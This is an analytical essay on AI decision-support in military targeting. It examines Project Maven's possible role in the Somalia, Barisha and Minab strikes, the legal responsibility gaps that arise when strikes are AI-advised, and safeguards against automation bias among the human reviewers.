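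This does not rule out a role for Maven, because one of its purposes is to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Each of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the toll per strike without any AI.

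The higher toll per strike could also be partly due to chance. The rates of 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 represent only about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear fairly often even if the risk to civilians had stayed the same. The number of deaths is even less stable, because one strike on a crowded building can change the total a lot.

The counts depend on who carried out each strike, which is hard to establish in Somalia because several forces operate there. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Narrow criteria may miss American strikes, since the United States has passed off some covert strikes as the work of others. If Airwars applied the same criteria throughout, this uncertainty affects both periods,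 but a change in other countries' activity could still distort the comparison.

Monthly figures would be a better test than two-year totals. The rules changed before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months of looser rules. If strikes and deaths jumped in those months, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second jump after December 2017 would suggest that Maven contributed, especially if there was no such jump in places with the same new rules but no Maven. The most direct test would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is therefore "nigh impossible".

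Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation that supports the importance of rules. The investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, covered 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025. It linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to the amount of civilian harm that commanders may accept. But it also used Airwars data, so any errors in that data would affect its findings too.

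Shabibi's most defensible claim is that there is no evidence for advocates' assertion that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures do not rule out a benefit either, because harm might have risen further without Maven. But it is reasonable to expect those who claim a benefit to support it with evidence, and the Pentagon has the records that could provide it.

The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Manson's book, as quoted in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained Maven's algorithms on drone footage from that country. The meaning of "accuracy" is also unclear. A model that misses 70 per cent of vehicles would find fewer targets, whereas one whose detections are 70 per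 cent false would make analysts check many locations with no vehicles.

### A vehicle in Barisha

In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. While most US surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

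A farm labourer named Barakat was in the vehicle. He told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The strike killed both friends, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so the claim that Maven was involved rests on her reporting.

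As far as anyone has disclosed, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is over who was inside, and nothing suggests that Maven identified the occupants. But the detection drew the commander's attention to the vehicle during a raid, when any unexpected vehicle could look like reinforcements or an escape. If Maven had missed it too, the three men might have driven past unharmed. A correct detection can therefore lead to a wrongful strike if the people who receive it have no good way to find out who or what has been detected.

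### Iran: how a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is Bloomberg's September investigation, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

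The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

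Reports of the death toll differ:

- In March, Livingstone gave at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials.
- In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave more than 165.
- An earlier Bloomberg article, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gave nearly 200, about 120 of them children.
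- Bloomberg's September investigation gave more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The two figures for children almost agree, so most of the uncertainty concerns the other victims.

US intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier, when it still was one. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that in 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and made a note in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database that planners use to develop targets, and nobody passed the note on to commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database.

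That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found long-standing deficiencies in it. Its more automated replacement is years behind schedule. Outdated records had caused trouble before, in the mid-2010s, when data on Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When tensions with North Korea rose in 2017, staff began updating several thousand old targets there, and the critical information alone took more than a year.

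Old images may not fully explain why nobody noticed the school. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old images, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that these did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the pitch and markings that were visible in 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or they were too coarse to show these features, or someone mistook the school for a naval facility because it was listed as one in the database.

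Staff had little time to recheck targets in the last days of February. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, staff had to assess and approve that many in a matter of days, after negotiations with Iran collapsed. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack. The United States chose the date, and the school was not going to move, so this was what Amoroso and colleagues call induced scarcity of time.

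The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams might have slowed the process down. They map where civilians live and work, and suggest ways to strike that put fewer of them at risk. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent in total, to fewer than 20 people. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, went from ten specialists to one. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a separate centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine.

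No one on these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials blamed the lack of one on both the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake. A review would at least have had someone looking for civilians, since targeting staff look for military sites.

### What part did Maven play in the Minab strike?

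The school was already misclassified in its record when staff loaded it into Maven with other potential targets. It was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such a list used to take hours, including the time spent judging how each target serves the operation's goals, but Maven cut much of this work to minutes. Nobody has disclosed how the software ranked the school, or whether a person picked it from a longer list.

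The officials' main complaint about AI is that Maven did not flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Some Centcom personnel expected it to, and it is unclear why. If the officials are right, automation bias led to an error of omission, because staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. The experiments with aircraft pictures could not measure errors of this kind. According to The New Republic, a defence official had described Maven as a "better layer of protection" for civilians. If Centcom staff heard similar claims, that could help explain their expectation.

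Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users rely on it for something else.

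After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed or how often it had raised a false alarm. The function may reduce the number of problems that go unflagged, but staff who know it exists will have better reason than before to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

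Other officials blamed people. In March, half a year before Bloomberg's investigation, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They argued that analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters. Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can.

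These sources and Bloomberg's officials largely agree that the wrong classification came from people and an old database, and no published account attributes it to AI. Whether AI would have avoided the mistake, as has been claimed, depends on the kind of AI. Software that compared new images with old ones, or searched the web for the address, might well have found the school, but software that took its targets from MIDB would have repeated the error faster. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers' normal work in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike includes asking for a computer-vision check if something looks odd. They did not know whether anyone asked for one in this case.

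NDTV's headline overstates the evidence by attributing the strike to an "AI kill chain". Officials cited by Bloomberg described an accumulation of smaller failures, including reliance on AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that people make the final decision on what to attack and when, and no report contradicts him.

Many people were involved in the process. US doctrine involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders before a launch crew receives its orders. Suppose each of these five groups has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a target is a school. If they work from independent information, the chance that all five miss it is about 17 per cent (0.7 to the fifth power). If they all look at the same record and the same old picture, they will tend to miss the same things, and in the worst case the chance that all five miss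 the school is 70 per cent. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the military classification remained high from stage to stage. Each reviewer may have been reassured that the previous one had raised no objection.

### Findings, denials and an unpublished inquiry

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported to the Human Rights Council. It had examined the Minab strike and another US attack on the same day, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people. According to the Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It said the country had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not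 binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict.

The finding does not depend on what Maven did, because an attacker has to verify a target whether the nomination comes from software or paper records. Images on sale to the public showed signs that the site had changed. A White House spokeswoman responded that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Defense Department declined to comment.

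The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike, although some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer many of the open questions. Cooper ordered it in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general's team submitted its findings in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, and Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the investigation. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he released the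 report. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review related to the strike.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Minab school report before the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report appears to have remained unpublished in late November. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news summary, put the death toll at more than 170 and said officials had still not named the causes.

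### Had the decision passed to the system?

A person's decision is more than a formality if they have time, information from outside the system and freedom to refuse. The table applies these conditions to the three strikes or practices with enough public detail. The Somali figures do not describe individual decisions, so they are not evidence of who or what decided on any of the strikes.

| | Time | Outside information | Freedom to refuse |
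|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as the officers described it | About 20 seconds | Little beyond the person's sex | Superiors pressed for more targets |
| Barisha | Unknown, in the middle of a raid | Limited, with most surveillance on the compound | Unknown |
| Minab | Days for more than 1,000 targets | Reviewers apparently shared one outdated record | Unknown |

Lavender is the clearest case of de facto delegation, if the officers told the truth and their experience was typical. Someone who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male relies on the software to determine whether he is a militant. Commanders still set the standard that the software applied to individuals. They decided how high a score had to be, how much corroboration to require and how many civilians a strike could kill, and they were free to tighten these limits. If, as the Israeli military says, analysts examined each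 target independently, there was no delegation in this sense.

In Barisha, Maven influenced what the commander looked at. As far as anyone knows, the commander himself decided to treat the vehicle as hostile. He may have decided badly or with almost no evidence, but the decision would have been delegated to Maven only if forces were striking whatever it detected, and there is no sign that they were.

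Minab is harder to classify. Several people reviewed the target, but apparently none of them independently judged whether the building was military. They deferred mainly to a database entry that people had written years earlier. Maven sped that entry through the process and seemed to make it more credible to some staff. A headquarters with paper files and the same deadline could have made the same mistake, although it would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets in time.

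As with the Patriot crews, one disaster doesn't show how often the reviewers caught other mistakes. The Pentagon inquiry could report how many sites the reviewers removed from the list because they found civilians there, without revealing how any particular piece of intelligence reached the United States.

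## Who is responsible when an AI-advised strike is unlawful?

Many people handled the Minab target, but the Pentagon has not publicly held any of them responsible. Some philosophers and lawyers think AI can lead to this result even when nobody conceals anything, because no single person has both the knowledge and the control that blame requires. They call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) also applies the term to acts by "a human relying on an algorithm", which covers decision support.

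### The argument for a gap

For an AI DSS, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are fully to blame for an unlawful strike only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it.
2. The officer who approved the strike lacked knowledge, control or both.
3. Nobody else had both.
4. Therefore nobody is fully to blame.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

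The requirement of knowledge and control is too strict. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message did not know the cyclist was there, but we blame her because she should have looked. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but she had it when she set off tired. The requirement becomes plausible if it also covers what people should have known and what they could have controlled earlier, but this makes it harder to show that the approving officer is blameless.

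The approving officer's share of the blame depends on the procedure. She had ninety seconds to judge the warehouse, so she could not have found out that it held food. But she knew she had checked nothing, and she approved the strike anyway. She has a better excuse if her superiors punished refusals or assured her that the software was thoroughly tested. Even so, she is probably partly to blame, though less than someone who ignored a clear warning.

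The claim that nobody else had knowledge and control is weak for decision support, because other people choose the score threshold, the review time and the number of sources. Organisations can still separate knowledge from control. An engineer may know that the software makes mistakes about recently sold houses without knowing that an army uses it to choose houses to bomb, and the officer who knows how the army uses it may not know how often it is wrong. At Minab, an analyst noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the commanders.

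This separation does not excuse a person whose job was to bring the information together. Each person's blame also does not shrink because others share it. If two guards ignore the same alarm, each is fully to blame for the theft, because either could have stopped it. Some wrongful strikes will still happen when the system is well tested, the procedure is careful and everyone acts reasonably. Nobody is to blame for those, but such strikes also happen when people plan carefully without AI.

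The comparison with ordinary accidents is harder to defend when there are many strikes. Suppose tests show that 2 per cent of a system's nominations are wrong, and a commander orders strikes on 1,000 of them. Each approving officer can truthfully say that her target was 98 per cent likely to be valid. But the commander should expect about 20 wrongful strikes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of none is less than one in 500 million. He knows that his order will kill the wrong people, although nobody knows which strikes will do so. People also make errors when they draw up target lists, but armed forces rarely measure how many.

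### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators will take the blame for the failures of systems they barely controlled. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because blaming the operator protects the system and the people who built it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control.

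An approving officer could easily end up in this position. The log shows her name and the time she clicked "approve", but it may not show who decided that ninety seconds was enough time for her review. Official assurances that a person makes the final decision also direct attention to her.

Past military accidents only partly fit this pattern. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. Armed forces may be reluctant to blame operators who followed procedures that senior officers wrote. But when they do blame an operator, they may stop looking for anyone else at fault, so a moral crumple zone can hide her superiors' responsibility.

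### What does the law require?

International law has several separate rules on responsibility, and a strike can break one without breaking the others.

The duty to take feasible precautions comes first in practice. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that this duty applies well before an operator sees a name, when a force decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, how to sort people into that class and which features to use. For example, the duty should affect whether a force treats frequent changes of phone as a sign that someone is a fighter.

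Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that speed, system errors and cognitive biases can undermine these precautions and weaken human oversight. Their case study is Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza, where the facts are disputed, but their argument also holds for any force that receives target nominations faster than its staff can check them.

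Proportionality is judged by the standard of a "reasonable commander". *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, in good faith and on the information known at the time. A court therefore considers the civilian harm and military advantage that the commander could have expected before the strike, so a high death toll does not by itself prove that the strike was disproportionate.

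Dorsey fears that software will turn this judgement into arithmetic, with commanders anchoring on the program's casualty estimate. She sees a precedent in the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. This number determines who has to approve a strike, but staff can come to treat it as the number of deaths the law allows.

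Her argument raises the question of whether a reasonable commander would follow the system or doubt it. He cannot always follow it, because the law requires his own judgement, but nor can he always disregard it. If the software indicated that a building was full of families and he struck it anyway, a court would ask why he ignored the warning. A sensible answer is that he may rely on the system as far as tests in similar conditions support it, unless he has a specific reason for doubt, such as an out-of-date record.

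The standard may also change as armed forces become used to AI. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that recent operations struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours. They argue that if this pace becomes normal, people may treat more wrongful strikes as reasonable mistakes. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* also finds that AI is changing the law, which currently gives commanders considerable discretion. But the standard could also become stricter. If software can compare a target with a map of schools in seconds, a commander who skips this check will be harder to defend.

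A breach of these duties is not necessarily a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, in which a person foresees a risk and accepts it, and that the ICC confirmed this in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. An officer who honestly believes that she is attacking a fighter does not intend to attack a civilian, however careless she is. Additional Protocol I is broader. It makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary interprets as including recklessness. (The United States and Israel have ratified neither treaty, but the main rules on precautions and proportionality also bind them as customary law.)

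Even a recklessness test might not cover the approving officer. Marta Bo reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 article, summarised in the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. She found that lower standards of intent could still be insufficient in most cases where people and machines work together, because automation changes the conditions in which people think. An officer who trusts the software completely may not foresee any risk, so stronger automation bias makes it harder to prove that the officer knowingly accepted one.

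Command responsibility covers crimes that a commander did not order. He can be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. However, the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one.

A state is responsible for violations of international humanitarian law by its armed forces and must make reparation for them, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Someone still has to prove a violation, and an honest and reasonable mistake may not count as a violation.

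### One strike on the wrong house

A hypothetical strike shows how these rules combine. A system identifies a house as a militia leader's home, with a score of 0.91. He sold the house to a teacher eight months earlier, and the strike kills her and five relatives.

| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The ownership record was 14 months old | Flag the record or ask for a newer one |
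| Approving officer | The score, a photograph and an estimate of three civilians inside | Refuse within 90 seconds |
| Commander | Staff had reported four earlier strikes on houses whose occupants had moved | Require a second source and allow more time |
| Legal adviser | Only what was on the officer's screen | Object within 30 seconds |
| Supplier | In tests, the software wrongly nominated one in five recently sold houses | Fix the fault or warn the army clearly |

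The analyst was careless, and her army could discipline her. But she did not commit a war crime, because she believed the record. It is debatable whether she was one of "those who plan" the attack. If she had known about the sale and hidden it so that the army would kill the teacher, she could be guilty of murder, with the officer as her unwitting instrument.

The approving officer also believed that the militia leader lived there, so she probably did not commit a war crime under the Rome Statute. She may have done everything feasible in 90 seconds, but the house was a fixed target, so the army could have given her longer. Whether the three civilian deaths she expected were excessive depends on how important the militia leader was. The 90-second and 30-second limits come from a scenario in an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion. The article describes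 a commander who must answer for AI recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed", and argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard for judging that commander.

The commander bears the most responsibility. He knew about four similar mistakes and left the procedure unchanged although a second source was available, so he probably breached the duty to take precautions. A court that treats recklessness as enough for a war crime might convict him, but the ICC probably would not, because he wanted to hit militia leaders. He could not be convicted under command responsibility either, because his officer committed no crime. Criminal law therefore has a gap when a commander knowingly runs a dangerous procedure but the people who carry it out are innocent.

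The legal position changes if a drone crew reports children in the yard ten minutes before the strike and the commander does nothing. He now has specific information and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But prosecuting him for failing to act may be difficult. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a failure to act can normally count as committing a crime only if the crime is defined by its result. The crimes in Additional Protocol I are defined this way because they require death or serious injury, but the Rome Statute prohibits the conduct of directing an unlawful attack.

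The legal adviser did not make the decision, and could be criminally liable only for knowingly helping with a crime. But the adviser's approval may make the officer's decision look more reasonable than it was. An account of Israeli procedure in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes legal advisers who check the facts as well as the law, which an adviser cannot do with thirty seconds and the same screen as the officer.

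The ICC cannot prosecute the supplier, because it tries only individuals. An employee who helped with a war crime could in theory face charges, but selling faulty software is unlikely to meet the intent requirement. Civil claims are more promising in some countries. In the United States, a defence for military contractors depends partly on whether the company warned the government about dangers it knew of, so it would matter how clearly this supplier disclosed its test results. Contracts may also make the government responsible for the data, as Palantir argued after Minab.

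The state remains responsible even if every individual escapes conviction. Its forces could have checked who owned the house and had good reason to do so. Without proving which officer should have acted, a claimant could argue that the state failed to take feasible precautions. The UN mission criticised the United States over Minab in much the same way. The remedy would be compensation or an apology, not prison. The teacher's surviving relatives might struggle to find a court that could hear their claim, because foreign states usually have immunity in national courts.

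### Do the people who set the procedure close the gap?

Some critics reply that there is no responsibility gap, because someone always chooses to deploy the system and sets the rules for using it. The commander in the example decided to keep a procedure that had failed four times. An official who approves a poorly tested system risks other people's lives. Marijan argues that accountability begins with the training data, the assumptions in the software, the tests and the incentives to work quickly. Woodcock and Dorsey maintain that AI makes legal responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it.

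Woodcock and Dorsey use Minab as an example. In a Sky documentary, a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency said many records of possible targets had gone years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. He alleged that analysts repeatedly warned senior staff, who considered how the records were maintained acceptable. If this is true, some officials knew the records were unreliable long before Maven processed them. Woodcock and Dorsey think commanders should have known about the risk, and that using information known to be outdated is arguably reckless.

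The reply is convincing as a matter of ethics and largely convincing about states, but less so about criminal law. A senior official can be grossly careless without intending to attack civilians, and may not know about a particular strike. In large organisations, it can also be hard to prove that a warning reached the person who should have acted on it. The analyst's testimony is evidence that some managers knew about old records, but not that the commander who approved the Minab strike did.

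*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness". Commanders who authorise a high-risk AI DSS, or fail to prevent its use, would be liable for the resulting crimes unless they could show they had taken proper care. In the house example, the commander would have to explain why he did nothing after four wrongful strikes. This would give commanders a strong reason to demand tests and keep evidence of them. However, the Rome Statute protects defendants from having to disprove their guilt, and the ICC does not generally accept recklessness as sufficient for guilt, so states would probably have to amend the treaty. Cho's rule might also punish a commander who had taken care but could not prove it because the supplier withheld its test data.

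### A gap in the law or a failure to investigate?

When nobody faces punishment for an unlawful strike, outsiders often cannot tell whether the law has a gap or nobody applied it properly. One test is to imagine that investigators have every relevant record. The problem is the law if they still could not hold anyone responsible, and the investigation if they could.

In the example of the house, the ICC would probably acquit the commander even with complete records, because the evidence would show recklessness rather than intent. A court that accepts recklessness would close that gap in the law, but it would probably acquit him too if his staff had deleted the report on the four earlier strikes, because without it he would appear to have received no warning.

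Investigators of an AI-advised strike need to know who approved it, which version of the model nominated the target, what it displayed, which sources the officer opened and how long she spent on them. They also need earlier error reports and a record of who set the threshold. If engineers have retrained the model since the strike and kept no copy of the old version, nobody can rerun it to find out why it nominated the target. Marijan therefore wants the people involved to document their decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use.

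AI could make such investigations easier because software can record much of this automatically. The *Vincennes* inquiry used the ship's data tapes to correct the crew's memories, and a targeting system could preserve far more detail. Whether it does depends on the armed force and its suppliers.

Secrecy can block an investigation even when the records exist. The records may be classified or protected as trade secrets, or an ally may have supplied the software on condition that nobody else inspects it. The armed force may then be the only body able to investigate itself. It has evidence that outsiders lack, but it also has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass senior officers or require compensation. Outsiders cannot judge whether an unpublished inquiry, such as the one into Minab, was thorough.

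Even basic facts about a strike can take years to emerge. In 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Marijan, it took a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars to identify him, in 2026, as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting. Identifying him does not establish who approved the strike, what the software showed them or whether they had reason to doubt it.

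## Which safeguards keep the decision with people, and do they work?

Records can help investigators after an unlawful strike, but armed forces can also change how officers review targets before one happens. The table lists eight safeguards and the kind of evidence for each.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach users how and when the system fails | Controlled experiments with mixed results |
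| Judging before seeing the advice | Keep the software's answer from anchoring the officer's | A controlled experiment with a good result |
| Displaying uncertainty and data age | Show users which outputs to doubt | A controlled experiment on uncertainty; data age is mainly a proposal |
| Planted errors | Keep reviewers alert and measure what they catch | Indirect, from experiments on visual search |
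| Caps per reviewer | Leave time for each target | Mainly a proposal |
| A second independent source | Expose errors that the system cannot reveal | Mainly a proposal, with indirect support |
| Logs | Make people answerable and mistakes traceable | Indirect, from experiments on accountability |
| Testing officers and software together | Find out whether review reduces errors | Many experiments outside targeting |

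The experiments used flight simulators, image searches and similar tasks. They show which safeguards can change people's behaviour, but not how many wrongful strikes each would prevent.

### Training and planted errors

*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, tested training on people who worked in a simulated cockpit, alone or in pairs. Participants trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation. But they were no better at noticing events it failed to report, which is the kind of error officials described at Minab.

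Letting people see the system fail during training may also help. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system with a computer's help. Those who had seen the computer aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The West Point cadets also resisted wrong advice better than civilians, but that study compared existing groups and did not test the effect of training.

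In their study of automation accidents, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards that require users to show they understand a system. They cite Tesla as a warning. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars because the controls on its driver-assistance software might not prevent misuse. It issued a software update that added alerts and checks, but it required no training or test, and drivers could ignore the written summary. Armed forces could require users to requalify after each major update, but a force that retrains its vision models overnight, as US staff did in Ukraine, cannot retrain its officers as quickly.

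Reviewers also need to encounter errors often enough to keep looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Planting false nominations would make errors less rare and let the commander measure how many the reviewers catch.

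Suppose a headquarters gives each of its 20 reviewers 20 false nominations a month. A reviewer who catches 12 has a measured catch rate of 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent, so the commander should not use these results to rank reviewers. If the whole team catches 240 of 400, the plausible range for the team's rate is narrower, at about 55 to 65 per cent. Reviewing the 400 false nominations at 14.4 minutes each would take 96 hours, or eight of the team's roughly 600 shifts that month.

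The time reviewers spend on planted targets is a minor drawback, but someone could fire on one. The headquarters would need a reliable way to remove approved fakes before any order reached a launch crew. It could plant them only in exercises, but then reviewers would know they were being tested. Planted errors also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone has thought of.

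### Judging before seeing the advice

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations from an AI when they had to think before accepting its advice, for instance by first making their own choice. A targeting officer could likewise look at the images and phone records of the warehouse and write down what she thought it was and how sure she was before seeing the score of 0.87.

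If her first answer was "food depot" and she changed it after seeing the score, the headquarters would also know that the software had changed her mind. Over many cases where the truth later emerged, the headquarters could count how often such changes were mistakes.

Having reviewers examine each target unaided before they see the software's output takes time. If each unaided look takes 10 minutes, 1,000 targets a day would use 10,000 of the 14,400 minutes that 20 reviewers have. Examining a random tenth of the targets this way would use only 1,000 minutes and still show how often the software changes reviewers' minds, but the other 900 targets would not get an unaided look. The method also works poorly if the software has chosen which images the reviewer sees.

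### Displaying uncertainty and data age

McGuirl and Sarter tested a display of uncertainty in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Thirty flight instructors flew a simulator with a system that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change with conditions. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working. However, the pilots could soon see whether a response had worked, which a targeting officer often cannot.

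A display of data age needs only an accurate date, but it must be the date of the right event. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its classification, so the date of the last review could have made the record look up to date. The date of the last image that someone had checked against the classification would have been more useful.

Warnings also lose their effect if they appear constantly. If 700 of 1,000 records are labeled "old data", staff will probably learn to click past the label. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. A stricter design would hold strikes on any fixed target with an old record until someone had examined a recent image. This would delay some legitimate strikes, and commanders would want a way to override it.

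### Caps, second sources and logs

A cap on the number of targets each reviewer can examine per shift keeps reviewers from rushing to clear a backlog. If each review takes forty minutes, a reviewer can examine 18 targets in a 12-hour shift, so 20 reviewers can examine 360 a day. If the software nominates 1,000, the cap forces the commander to find more reviewers or leave 640 targets alone.

If the cap applies only to approvals, an officer who has used up her 18 approvals must refuse the next target even if it is sound. A cap on reviews avoids this problem, but neither cap prevents her from approving 18 targets in ten minutes and none for the rest of the shift.

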